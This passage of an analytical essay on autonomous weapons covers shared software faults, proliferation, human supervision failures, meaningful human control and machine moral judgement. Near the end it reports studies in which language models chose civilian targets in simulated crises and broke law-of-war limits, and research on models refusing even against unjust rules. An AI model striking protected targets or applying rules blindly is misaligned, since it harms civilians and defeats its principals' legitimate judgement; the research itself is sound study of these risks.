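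A thousand deaths in one night could overwhelm hospitals or start a wider war, even if scattered mistakes would kill as many people on average. Scattered mistakes also give a commander time to order everyone else to stop after the third wrongful shooting, but drones without radios can't receive that order.

A bad target profile, like a software bug, affects every weapon that uses it. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets, as the Zaporizhzhia drones were trained to do, is likely a war crime. Every drone with that training would repeat the wrong without anyone making a new decision.

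No fleet of autonomous weapons is publicly known to have failed all at once because of a shared software fault, but ordinary computers have. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Human errors can be connected too, as when a false rumour spreads through a regiment or an officer gives a criminal order. Engineers who find a software fault can correct it in every drone that returns to base, whereas no one can correct 1,000 soldiers at once. An army could also divide its drones among ten different programs. If each program had an independent 1% nightly risk of failure, a single failure would kill 100 people instead of 1,000, but at least one program would fail on nearly one night in ten. Dividing the drones helps only if the programs really are different, since ten programs trained on the same pictures may all fail to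 recognise the same ambulance.

### Who else gets the weapons

The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones costs a few hundred dollars, so price will not limit this technology to large states. About 100 countries already have access to military drones, according to MIT News. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that states have been so secretive about armed drones that a country using one and a country affected by it may interpret its use differently. Such misunderstandings become more likely with each new owner.

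Armed groups are acquiring drones as well, and low prices are only part of the reason. In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Chávez reports data on 998 groups between 1995 and 2019. Links to other groups were the strongest predictor of whether a group started a drone programme, and sponsorship by Iran also mattered. This suggests that groups have been held back by a lack of know-how and suppliers. Autonomy could make both easier to obtain or do without, because a group would need fewer trained pilots and a captured drone may carry its software with it.

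Armed groups can already kill civilians with car bombs. The greater danger of autonomous weapons may be that a group could attack many places at once without finding many people willing to carry out the attacks, though it could still run out of explosives. The weapons' low prices also help small countries resist large ones, so anyone who wants only rich states to have them has to explain why a poor country that has been invaded should do without them.

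### Soldiers who might refuse

Soldiers can refuse wicked orders, and this sometimes protects a ruler's own citizens as well as prisoners. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. In Beijing in 1989, however, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators, and the government imprisoned him, found other commanders, and killed a great many people.

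If a massacre needs the cooperation of 20 unit commanders, each 90% likely to obey, the chance that all of them do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If autonomous weapons reduce the number needed to two equally obedient technicians, the chance is 81%. Grey and Segerie describe this as a general danger of AI, which can let one person do what used to take a team. The calculation treats each decision as independent, but soldiers watch one another, so one refusal may encourage others, and a ruler with few soldiers faces less of that risk.

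There is no public evidence that a government has used autonomous weapons against its own citizens, and a loyal squad of remote pilots might serve a dictator nearly as well. A dictator also needs police, officials and engineers, who can strike or desert. Soldiers' independence can be dangerous too, because armies have overthrown elected governments, and machines do not mutiny. But a democracy can guard against coups in other ways, such as by dividing command, while citizens whose ruler controls the courts and the press may have no protection left except soldiers' reluctance to shoot.

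### What a single state should count

A government's purchase of drones will not cause any of these dangers by itself, but that is no excuse for ignoring them. Grey and Segerie note that such risks can emerge from the way many actors interact, even if no single system behaves badly. To show why the excuse fails, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, even though each could truthfully say that he had made no noticeable difference.

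A better approach is to estimate how much risk the state's own choice adds. Suppose 20 states field autonomous weapons, which together raise the yearly chance of an accidental war by one percentage point, and such a war would kill a million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths a year, or 500 for each state. If the weapons save 200 of a state's soldiers a year and bring no other benefit, that state's share of the expected deaths exceeds the number of lives saved.

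Dividing the risk equally among the states is only a first guess. A spiral between machines needs two sides, and 20 states form 190 pairs. If every pair is equally dangerous, the last state to join adds 19 pairs and so a tenth of the total risk, or 1,000 expected deaths. The first states to use the weapons probably contribute most to their spread, because they show everyone else that the weapons work, while the twentieth adds little to what is already known.

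A state can also add less to these dangers without giving up the weapons. It might use them only against incoming missiles, limit how strongly they return fire, refuse to export them, and forbid its police to use them.

Weighing these dangers is mainly a job for governments. A minister who orders 100,000 drones should consider how they might affect world peace, but a lieutenant need not do so before launching one to stop an attack on a village.

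## Is a supervising human enough?

A government worried about these dangers could require a person to supervise every weapon, either to approve each strike or to stop the bad ones. Two air-defence disasters suggest how little such supervision can achieve. In one, the crew overlooked correct information from its system, and in the other, crews trusted information that was wrong.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot

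The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes had full control of their missiles when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The ship's Aegis system, a network of radars and computers, tracked the airliner accurately. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes the crew's mistakes. One operator picked up a military identification signal, possibly from an aircraft still on the ground at the airport, and announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. Another wrongly reported that it was descending, although his screen showed the correct altitude. An air-warfare officer passed this report on to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking his own display. The officer said afterwards that he'd had no reason to doubt his colleagues.

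Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after hearing of a possible threat, while he was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. The investigators suspected "scenario fulfillment", the habit of seeing what one expects, which Arkin also cited as a weakness of human soldiers. They concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's computers, he "might not have engaged".

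Aegis would not necessarily have done better alone. It could not identify types of aircraft, and a machine set to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would have fired at this one. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. General George Crist, who ordered the inquiry, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. The military was also judging its own equipment, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that naval leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis. But the ship's recorded data support the main finding that the mistake was human.

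In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries' software had classified the friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", and weak communications left some batteries nearly cut off. Hawley, in *Patriot Wars*, likewise blames a mix of human and machine failures.

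Patriot crews had good reason to doubt the software whenever it indicated that they should fire, even though it was almost always right about aircraft. Their trust may have seemed reasonable because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or one per roughly 20,000 sorties. But the same batteries had only nine enemy missiles to fire at, so two of the eleven targets they engaged, nearly one in five, were friendly.

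Operators need skill to know when to doubt an automated weapon. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that an Army Research Laboratory team blamed "undisciplined automation" and called for more effective operator control and a reassessment of how much expertise crews need. A spokesman for Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board had confirmed that the system performed as designed. That is not very reassuring, because a crew trained to trust the software could hardly check it.

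### Twenty seconds

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army was relying heavily on AI-generated lists of people to attack in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Personnel reportedly approved recommendations from a system called Lavender after about 20 seconds' thought. Reportedly, the list had 37,000 names and the error rate was 10%. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, describes the report and the dispute over it.

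The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and called the published figures "baseless in fact".

If the figures were right, one person could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours (37,000 × 20 seconds), or five working weeks, and some 3,700 of the names would have been mistakes. Twenty seconds is long enough to read a name and a score, but not to examine the evidence behind them. If the army's account is right, though, analysts could have spent hours on a target before the 20-second approval, so the approval time alone doesn't show how carefully the target was reviewed.

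So the time an approval takes can't show by itself whether the check was real. It would help more to know how often approvers said no and what evidence they had apart from the software's output. An approver with no separate evidence can only check that the software has produced an answer. The Cove's article proposes that a legal adviser ask, before each strike, whether the target is lawful on evidence held "independent of the AI".

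On either account, people approved the targets, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense. The dispute is about whether their approval was a meaningful check.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

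If soldiers are similar, a brief introduction to AI could make operators more likely to trust it too much than no introduction would. The study can't establish this, because the participants came from the general public and the researchers did not control how much each of them knew about AI. Still, the findings are a reason to be wary of giving operators only half an hour's training.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the images unmarked, and had to remember whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave advice, and they could change their minds. The advice was random, yet participants reversed their decision in most cases when the robot disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell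 from roughly 70% to little better than chance.

The task was deliberately hard, and taking advice is sensible when your memory is poor and you don't know that the adviser is guessing. The experiment is less worrying for an operator with a live picture, who can look again, than for an approver who has a few seconds, a blurred image and a machine recommendation presented with high confidence.

This kind of deference could remove most of the benefit of a review. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes, 100 of them wrong, and an officer working alone would spot 80 of the wrong ones. If the officer defers to the software in two-thirds of those 80 cases, the review stops only about 27 wrong strikes and lets 73 through. Either way, the records would show an officer's approval on every strike that went ahead. An army could test its reviewers by planting known false targets in exercises and counting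 how many they reject.

Lack of time matters too, because somebody has to decide what happens to proposals that nobody has examined. Suppose the officer has time to examine only 250 of the 1,000 proposals, spots 80% of the wrong ones among those 250, and never rejects a right one.

| | Right strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Officer approves only what they have examined | 225 | 5 |
| Strikes go ahead unless the officer vetoes them | 900 | 80 |
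| Officer clicks to approve everything unexamined | 900 | 80 |

The officer who approves proposals without examining them is formally in the loop, but the outcome is the same as if that officer were on the loop and too busy to look. Whether a veto is good enough depends on what the software is attacking. If the 675 extra correct strikes destroy incoming missiles, they could well be worth 75 extra mistaken strikes on empty drones, but 75 mistaken strikes on people in a town would be very hard to justify.

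### What makes control meaningful?

Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and wanted governments to require such control over individual attacks. Five years later, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven complained that policymakers and engineers still had no detailed theory of what it meant. They proposed two conditions for it, which Wood (2026) sets out and criticises in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*.

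The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Those reasons include plain facts, such as that an object is a tank. The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person to have a proper moral understanding of what the system does, so that its behaviour can be traced back to that person.

The Patriot shootdowns seem to fail the first condition, because an aircraft being friendly is a decisive reason not to fire and the battery did not respond to it. They may also fail the second, since crews who had learned to trust the software may not have understood when it was likely to be wrong. Adding a person who presses a button satisfies neither condition unless that person can supply the reasons the machine misses.

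Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think autonomous weapons will fail the tracking condition, because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them. Wood replies that people control many things that track no reasons at all. He imagines setting his office thermostat in the morning, with no chance to change it later, and forgetting that a colleague is coming who has a medical condition and could fall ill in the cold. The thermostat can't respond to the colleague's needs, but Wood still controls it, and he is at fault for not thinking ahead.

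Wood's argument is persuasive about thermostats. But a defender of the tracking condition could reply that it should apply to the thermostat and its owner together, and that the pair did fail to respond to a moral reason. Wood means control over a tool, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want control that keeps the tool's effects in line with what matters. Wood himself says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has control over the gun, but that person plainly isn't keeping its effects in line with what matters.

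### Different control for different weapons

No single rule for human control will suit both a ship's gun and a drone over a city, so Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, propose that the control required should depend on what the weapon attacks, where it is used, and how it works. They want human control to prevent disasters when the machine fails, keep someone criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives.

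Building on a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they distinguish five arrangements.

| Arrangement | When they would allow it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| Software selects a target and a person must approve it | For planned attacks on targets that people chose earlier, or for attacks on people where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas |
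| Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Only for defence against objects, such as incoming shells |
| Software selects and attacks with nobody involved | Never, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the choice is still really a person's |

States would have to agree on every exception to the default. The requirement would be stricter for weapons that loiter, learn or work in swarms, because they are harder to predict.

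Armed forces sometimes set their own limits on autonomous targeting. The Royal Air Force asked for a laser mode on the Brimstone missile because an early version, which could only search for its own targets, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

The proposal is more useful than a single standard, but its categories describe only who does what and leave out how well they do it. A tired officer choosing from five suggested targets may defer to the software as much as one approving a single target. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly address this problem by requiring weapons to explain their suggestions and training to cover the ways the weapons fail. They also say that automation bias gets worse when a person can only veto, but they give no figures. By making an exception for very tight limits, they concede Wood's main claim that control before launch can sometimes be enough.

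### Can control end at launch?

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Wood and would prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons. A programmer can tell a machine to shoot only at armed figures in light-blue uniforms with nobody near them, but Miller doubts that such stand-ins for the rule of distinction will ever reliably match it. He therefore argues that someone who understands the rule must be able to step in.

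Miller prefers in-the-loop weapons wherever they can do the job, but would allow on-the-loop weapons in some situations where they can't:

- People have enough time and information to judge each attack and override it.
- There are too many attackers to judge one by one, but a commander can decide whether the response should begin and can halt it at any point. Miller's example is a long battle against many crewed enemy fighters, with no civilians in the area.
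- A single attacker leaves no time for a reliable judgement, civilians are close by, and failing to stop a real attack would kill a great many people. Miller treats this as an acute dilemma in which using the weapon could be justified.

The last situation is awkward for Miller's view. The operator could press the stop button but would have no time to find out whether to press it. If using the weapon is right, that is because a commander had already judged the risks well, and the operator adds almost nothing. The risk that an enemy will jam communications is also an obvious reason to build an out-of-the-loop weapon instead of an on-the-loop one, though Miller finds it hard to see why anyone would.

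Wood thinks a commander's good judgement before sending the weapon can be enough. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it at night when farmers are indoors, limit its range and flying time, and require several sensors to agree before it attacks. If the commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square and the weapon does so, Wood says it has extended the commander's will, even though nobody could contact it. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the commander accepted that risk, as a soldier does when throwing a grenade into a building full of enemies.

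He contrasts this with software that leads people to let it decide for them. When a machine recommends a target first, its answer shapes everything the person thinks afterwards, and someone who simply defers to it is no longer making moral choices. Wood calls such people "meat-robots pressing buttons". In his view, an officer who approves a human target in 20 seconds may have less control than one who plans an attack on tanks and then loses contact with the weapon.

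More approvals don't necessarily mean more control. But a commander can offload judgement onto an autonomous weapon too, by accepting the manufacturer's settings without asking what they mean. Wood requires users to be competent, assumes they act in good faith, and rules out weapons that keep learning in the field. He also accepts that people can use a weapon wrongly while controlling it, so even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't show that launching the weapon was permissible.

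Miller and Wood agree that machines are not moral agents and that people remain responsible for what they do with them. They disagree about whether someone must be able to respond to moral reasons that arise after launch. Miller holds that the rules of war require judgement in the situation itself, so someone must be able to intervene. Wood holds that a competent judgement about a kind of target, within a limited place and time, already covers each attack that follows from it.

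Whether Miller or Wood is right seems to depend on the setting. A supervisor's benefit is roughly the chance that something happens after launch that should stop the attack, multiplied by the chance that the supervisor notices and acts in time. Suppose those chances are 5% and 60% for a slow drone over a town. A supervisor then prevents 30 wrongful attacks per 1,000 launches, and Miller's demand looks right. In an empty desert, the chance that something happens that should stop the attack might be only 0.1%. The supervisor then prevents fewer than one per 1,000, and Wood's view is more plausible.

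If a very fast weapon is used near a town, there may still be a reason to stop 5% of its attacks, but the supervisor may have only a 1% chance of acting on it. Out of 1,000 attacks, the supervisor would again stop fewer than one on average, although 50 should be stopped. A commander should decide whether to use that weapon as if nobody were supervising it.

### When software chooses the evidence

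Wood's argument depends on the commander being able to foresee roughly what the machine will do. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that commanders can't do this with AI agents, which are language models that can plan their own steps, use tools and remember earlier results. A commander might tell an agent in plain English to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent would then choose which sensors to consult, which reports to rely on, and when to ask a person for help.

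It is unclear how far armies have got in adopting AI agents. Davidovic cites a US military strategy from January 2026 that calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

Davidovic proposes a minimum standard for any form of human control. A person's judgement must be a key part of both why an attack happened and what justifies it. Having a person sign off on an attack may not meet this standard. Suppose a police officer tells a prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the innocent suspect faces trial mainly because of what the officer left out. Davidovic thinks a commander is in the prosecutor's position when an AI agent decides what evidence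 the commander sees.

Davidovic argues that even though people designed and tested the agent, what its designers or commanders intended may explain very little about a particular strike, because the agent breaks its orders into new goals and revises them as its memory grows. People monitoring the agent as it works would need a second AI, because the agent would process far too much for them to follow on their own. They would then be judging whether the second AI worked properly rather than whether the target was lawful.

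The argument does not apply in the same way to the staff who have always filtered information for commanders, because they are moral agents and their judgement is also human judgement. The comparison with the prosecutor is weaker, because the police officer held back decisive information. An agent that displayed the evidence it had rejected would leave the commander more to decide, at least if there was time to read it. Davidovic bases the claim on how these agents work, not on trials with officers. An experiment could test it by giving some officers the raw reports and others an agent's selection, then comparing the targets they approve.

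Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic, and recommends that armies stop treating human approval as their main protection where it can't be effective. They should test the agents much more thoroughly and keep some limits in ordinary code that no language model interprets. One such limit would be a fixed list of hospitals that the software may never propose as targets. The list would work even if the officer approved every proposal, but it wouldn't protect any hospital missing from it.

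## Can a machine make the moral judgement itself?

People build one moral judgement into a machine in advance when they give it a list of hospitals it may never propose as targets. Ronald Arkin, who thinks machines could behave better in war than frightened or angry soldiers, wanted to build in many more such judgements. In 2009 he and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described an "ethical governor", a program that checks every attack a weapon is about to make and blocks those that fail its tests. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits.

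### Arkin's ethical governor

The governor stands between the software that proposes an attack and the machinery that carries it out. Once the sensors have identified a target with enough confidence, the governor applies three tests in order:

1. It compares the attack with a list of prohibitions, taken from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. The list forbids striking a hospital, for example, or attacking outside the assigned area.
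2. It looks for a positive requirement to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. An attack that breaks no rule still fails if nothing requires it.
3. It estimates the harm to civilians and weighs it against the military importance of the target. It searches for the least harmful way to attack, and blocks the attack if even that would do too much harm.

Failing any one test stops the attack. The second test is a good feature, because it makes holding fire the default.

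Arkin's team tested the governor in simulations. In one case, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed an attack that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

People had to supply the numbers behind that decision. The team ranked the importance of targets from 1 to 5 and chose how much civilian harm each rank would allow, stressing that the values were hypothetical. Rank 2 allowed only low harm, and rank 3 allowed medium harm. The team described this mission's targets once as fairly unimportant and once as moderately important. If "moderately important" means rank 3, the choice between those descriptions could decide whether a dozen civilians live.

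Applying the prohibitions also takes judgement. The governor has a rule for wounded fighters: someone who is out of the fight counts as a non-combatant, and the weapon should call friendly forces to take them prisoner. Suppose a man with a bullet in his leg is lying beside his rifle and moves his arm. He may be reaching for the rifle, feeling for a bandage, or trying to raise his hand. The rule protects him only if he is out of the fight, but it provides no way to determine whether he is. Something else would have to make that judgement before the governor could enforce it. Arkin's team acknowledged that their research assumed a machine could identify targets accurately.

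Arkin could reply that a soldier also has to guess, and may shoot out of fear. That is true, but then the quality of the guess matters most, and the governor does not improve it. It is also unclear whether any army wants such a program. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Defense Department intended to use his design.

### Can anyone write morality down?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that better sensors would not solve the problem. (Strawser also thinks armies have a duty to use remote-controlled drones.) Their first argument is that no machine can make moral judgements, because somebody would have to write morality down as rules for it to follow, and nobody can do that.

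Many philosophers accept the second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that any code of conduct, however carefully drawn up, will seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Even John Stuart Mill, who thought morality rests on a single principle, accepted that practical rules of conduct have exceptions. A general who orders his troops never to fire near a church has given a good rule, but he would probably want them to break it if the enemy were shooting villagers from the tower.

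The first premise looks much weaker than it did in 2015. Arkin's governor follows written rules, but engineers now train most advanced AI systems on examples, which lets the systems learn patterns that nobody has written down. Purves and his colleagues drew on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that a computer following formal rules could reproduce the unspoken know-how behind human skill. This doubt does not obviously apply to a system that learned from millions of pages of human argument. Such a system may still have learned the wrong lessons, and only testing can show whether it has.

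### Language models and the law of war

The simplest test is whether a model refuses a plainly unlawful request. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight language models 322 prompts asking for help breaking the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, and the best refused more than 98%. Some explained which rules the request would break, while others refused without explanation.

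An unlawful option is harder to avoid when it sits among lawful ones and nobody points it out. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played nations in conflict and chose what to strike. All three chose to strike civilian objects, from an average of 0.90 times per simulation for Gemini to 3.47 for Llama. GPT-4o was also among the models that refused more than 98% of the unlawful requests in the other experiment. The nuclear wargames showed a similar difference between answering a single question and acting in a crisis over many turns.

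Drinkall also scored each strike for the civilian casualties it would likely cause. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The later strikes were not necessarily disproportionate, since their targets may have been more important. But aiming at civilian objects is unlawful whatever military advantage it brings.

Those models are now old. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer ones in January and February 2026. They took 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and added legal problems such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. Experts in military law turned the legal rules into checklists, and three language models used them to mark the answers. The compliance score is the share of cases in which a legal limit applied and the model's recommendation respected it.

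| Models | Legal compliance | Situations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Three large open models | 75.6 to 82.2% | 2.9 to 5.1% |
| Three small models | 31.0 to 38.5% | 0.7 to 1.5% |

Even the best model broke the law about once in every twelve opportunities, a compliance rate of about 92%. But the situations contained many legal traps, and Li and colleagues tested only models, so the result does not show whether a human captain would have done better. Nor is 92% an upper limit, because companies have since released stronger models.

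Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27%. The leading models mostly erred in close cases, where they had to weigh civilian harm against several military aims at once. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals with no sign of having recognised them as protected. Across all the models, the main problem was failing to recognise that a rule applied, rather than recognising it and breaking it. This may be why reasoning before answering raised compliance, by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that could do it. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 94.5%.

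Missing information worsened decisions much more. On a 0-to-1 scale of tactical quality, Claude Opus 4.6's decisions scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 with 40% of it removed, and 0.52 with 60% removed. Replacing 40% of it with contradictory reports lowered the score to 0.48. The models generally did not become more cautious or ask for clarification. If a description no longer mentioned terrain or nearby civilians, they often just compared the number of troops on each side. These scores measure tactics rather than law, but a commander who overlooks civilians because nobody mentioned them also makes a moral mistake.

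The models that did best ran on their makers' servers, so a weapon could consult them only over a communications link. A drone without a link has the greatest need for its own judgement, but it would have to carry a much smaller model. Li and colleagues ran the small models on a gaming laptop, where they took roughly 17 to 31 seconds per decision. Compressing one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, to make it faster cut its legal compliance from 31% to 7.5%. The researchers see this as a loss of ethical restraint, but the model's tactics were so poor that it may not have understood the situations. Small models are improving, so these results don't prove that none could ever pass, but they are a reason to test the version a weapon would actually carry.

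Small differences between the leading models may not be meaningful, because three of the nine models marked the answers, including their own. The markers could also have made mistakes. In a check on 27 situations, five models using the experts' checklists agreed with human experts about 89% of the time on average.

### What a checklist cannot test

When the same five models marked the 27 situations without checklists, their agreement with the experts fell to about 71%, or roughly 19 situations instead of 24. They also wrongly judged 20% of the lawful decisions to be unlawful, compared with about 6% when they had the checklists. So a good deal of what the experts knew, even about proportionality, could be written down in a form that helped the models. This counts against an extreme version of the claim that nobody can put moral judgement into rules.

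A test that marks answers against a list of rules does not refute McDowell, whose claim is about cases in which following the rules would be wrong. Such a test cannot show whether a model recognises those cases. A model could apply the rules perfectly, score 100%, and still order a strike that a decent officer would call off.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It finds that language models refuse to help people get round rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Such caution may be sensible in a chatbot, which cannot check a stranger's story, but it could be a serious fault in a weapon. Soldiers who treated every rule as binding would not have refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991 if the coup's leaders had issued the order in the proper form.

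Together, the tests show that a machine can apply vague legal standards to situations that nobody programmed it for. That is enough to reject the first premise of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument as it applies to law. Researchers have barely tested whether a machine can also tell when the law is not enough.

### Measuring ethical difficulty

DARPA, the American military's research agency, is trying to develop better tests through a programme called ASIMOV. The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. It does not build weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. Keller describes a two-phase programme lasting 24 months in *COVAR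 to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.

One of the contractors, Kitware, helped develop a test called REBAR. Duality AI (2025), which supplies the simulator, describes its partnership with Kitware as part of ASIMOV. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) break down five principles that the American military has adopted for AI, such as reliability, into 135 things that a computer can measure in a simulated mission. They tried the method on a small drone that searched for objects such as a mobile radar and reported them, without attacking anything.

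REBAR's example of a difficulty scale shows how easily a test of ethics can become a test of perception. It rates the "ethical difficulty" of recognising a vehicle by the time of day, the rain, the fog and the drone's altitude. These conditions matter morally, because a drone that cannot see properly may get people killed, but they don't make it harder to know what is right. Even when a drone flying low on a clear day at noon can easily see a wounded man beside his rifle, it is just as hard to judge whether attacking him would be right. REBAR can also vary the number of bystanders, which is closer to an ethical difficulty, though a crowd may only make the target harder to see.

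The score can also mislead, because a system can raise it by failing a test. The difficulty of the easiest test a system passes sets its score. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a system that passes three tests with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50 scores 30. On a second run it fails the easiest test, and its score rises to 50. A general who looked only at the score would prefer the second run, even though the system did worse. The failure does show up in a separate confidence figure, which falls from 100% to about 67%.

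A deeper problem is that the standard depends partly on what the commander wants. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, adherence to the commander's intent is a key part of the programme. Measuring this is reasonable for a tool, since a commander needs to know that it will do what they want. But the more a test rewards obedience, the less it can reveal about moral judgement, which sometimes requires refusing the commander.

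### The right thing for the wrong reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument is that even if a machine did the right thing every time, it would not do it for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who joins the army during a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnic group. He obeys every rule and kills only enemy soldiers. Most people would still be disturbed to have him in the army, because someone who kills in war ought to do so for a reason such as defending others. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by other people's suffering. They think a machine is like the sociopath because it cannot act for moral reasons at all.

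But ordinary soldiers often fail this test too. A conscript may fire because he fears his sergeant, hates the enemy or wants to go home. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On this view, preferring soldiers only for their reasons makes sense only if the soldiers are ideal.

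Purves and his colleagues reply that although an army cannot keep out every sociopath, a government does something different when it chooses to fight its wars with thousands of them. The distinction is fair, but it does not help much with the case of conscripts, because a government that drafts frightened 19-year-olds also knows in advance that many of them will not be thinking about justice when they shoot.

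The argument also has to be weighed against the lives at stake. Suppose soldiers choose the wrong target in 20 of every 100 attacks, and a machine does so in 5. Anyone who still prefers soldiers because they can act for the right reasons has to believe that having the right motive in the other 80 attacks is worth 15 more wrongful ones, assuming the soldiers have that motive in all 80. The victims of those 15 attacks could reasonably object. Purves and his colleagues accept this kind of trade-off, describing their argument as a strong reason against such weapons, but one that a large enough improvement in behaviour could outweigh.

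Their own landmine example shows how odd the argument can become. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, but their hypothetical mine can tell soldiers from children and explodes only under soldiers. They concede that this mine would be a moral improvement in that respect, yet their objection applies only to it, because an ordinary mine doesn't select whom to kill. If the objection applies only once a weapon starts sparing children, it can't be the main thing wrong with the weapon.

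Other philosophers reject the argument altogether. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* holds that both of the trio's arguments rest on an incoherent assumption and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also concludes that the second argument is unsound. (He is not the Simpson who wrote with Müller.)

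The argument's weakest point seems to be its assumption that a weapon can be enough of an agent to decide who dies but not enough of one to have reasons. If a weapon merely carries out a commander's plan to stop tanks from shelling a town, the commander has a good reason for the attack, and the weapon doesn't need the right motive any more than a rifle does. If the weapon really does decide for itself, it is less obvious that it has no reasons.

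Purves and his colleagues could answer that the commander has a reason to destroy tanks of that kind, but nobody has a reason for choosing this tank over the one beside it. That is true of these weapons, but also of a lot of artillery fire, so it is a special reason to object to the machine only if choosing a particular victim without a reason is worse than leaving the victim to chance.

### A lawyer's answer and a moral agent

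A moral agent must understand moral reasons and act on them. Correct answers about the law are at most evidence of understanding. They are not enough to show moral agency, since a reference book on the law of war contains many correct answers and is not an agent.

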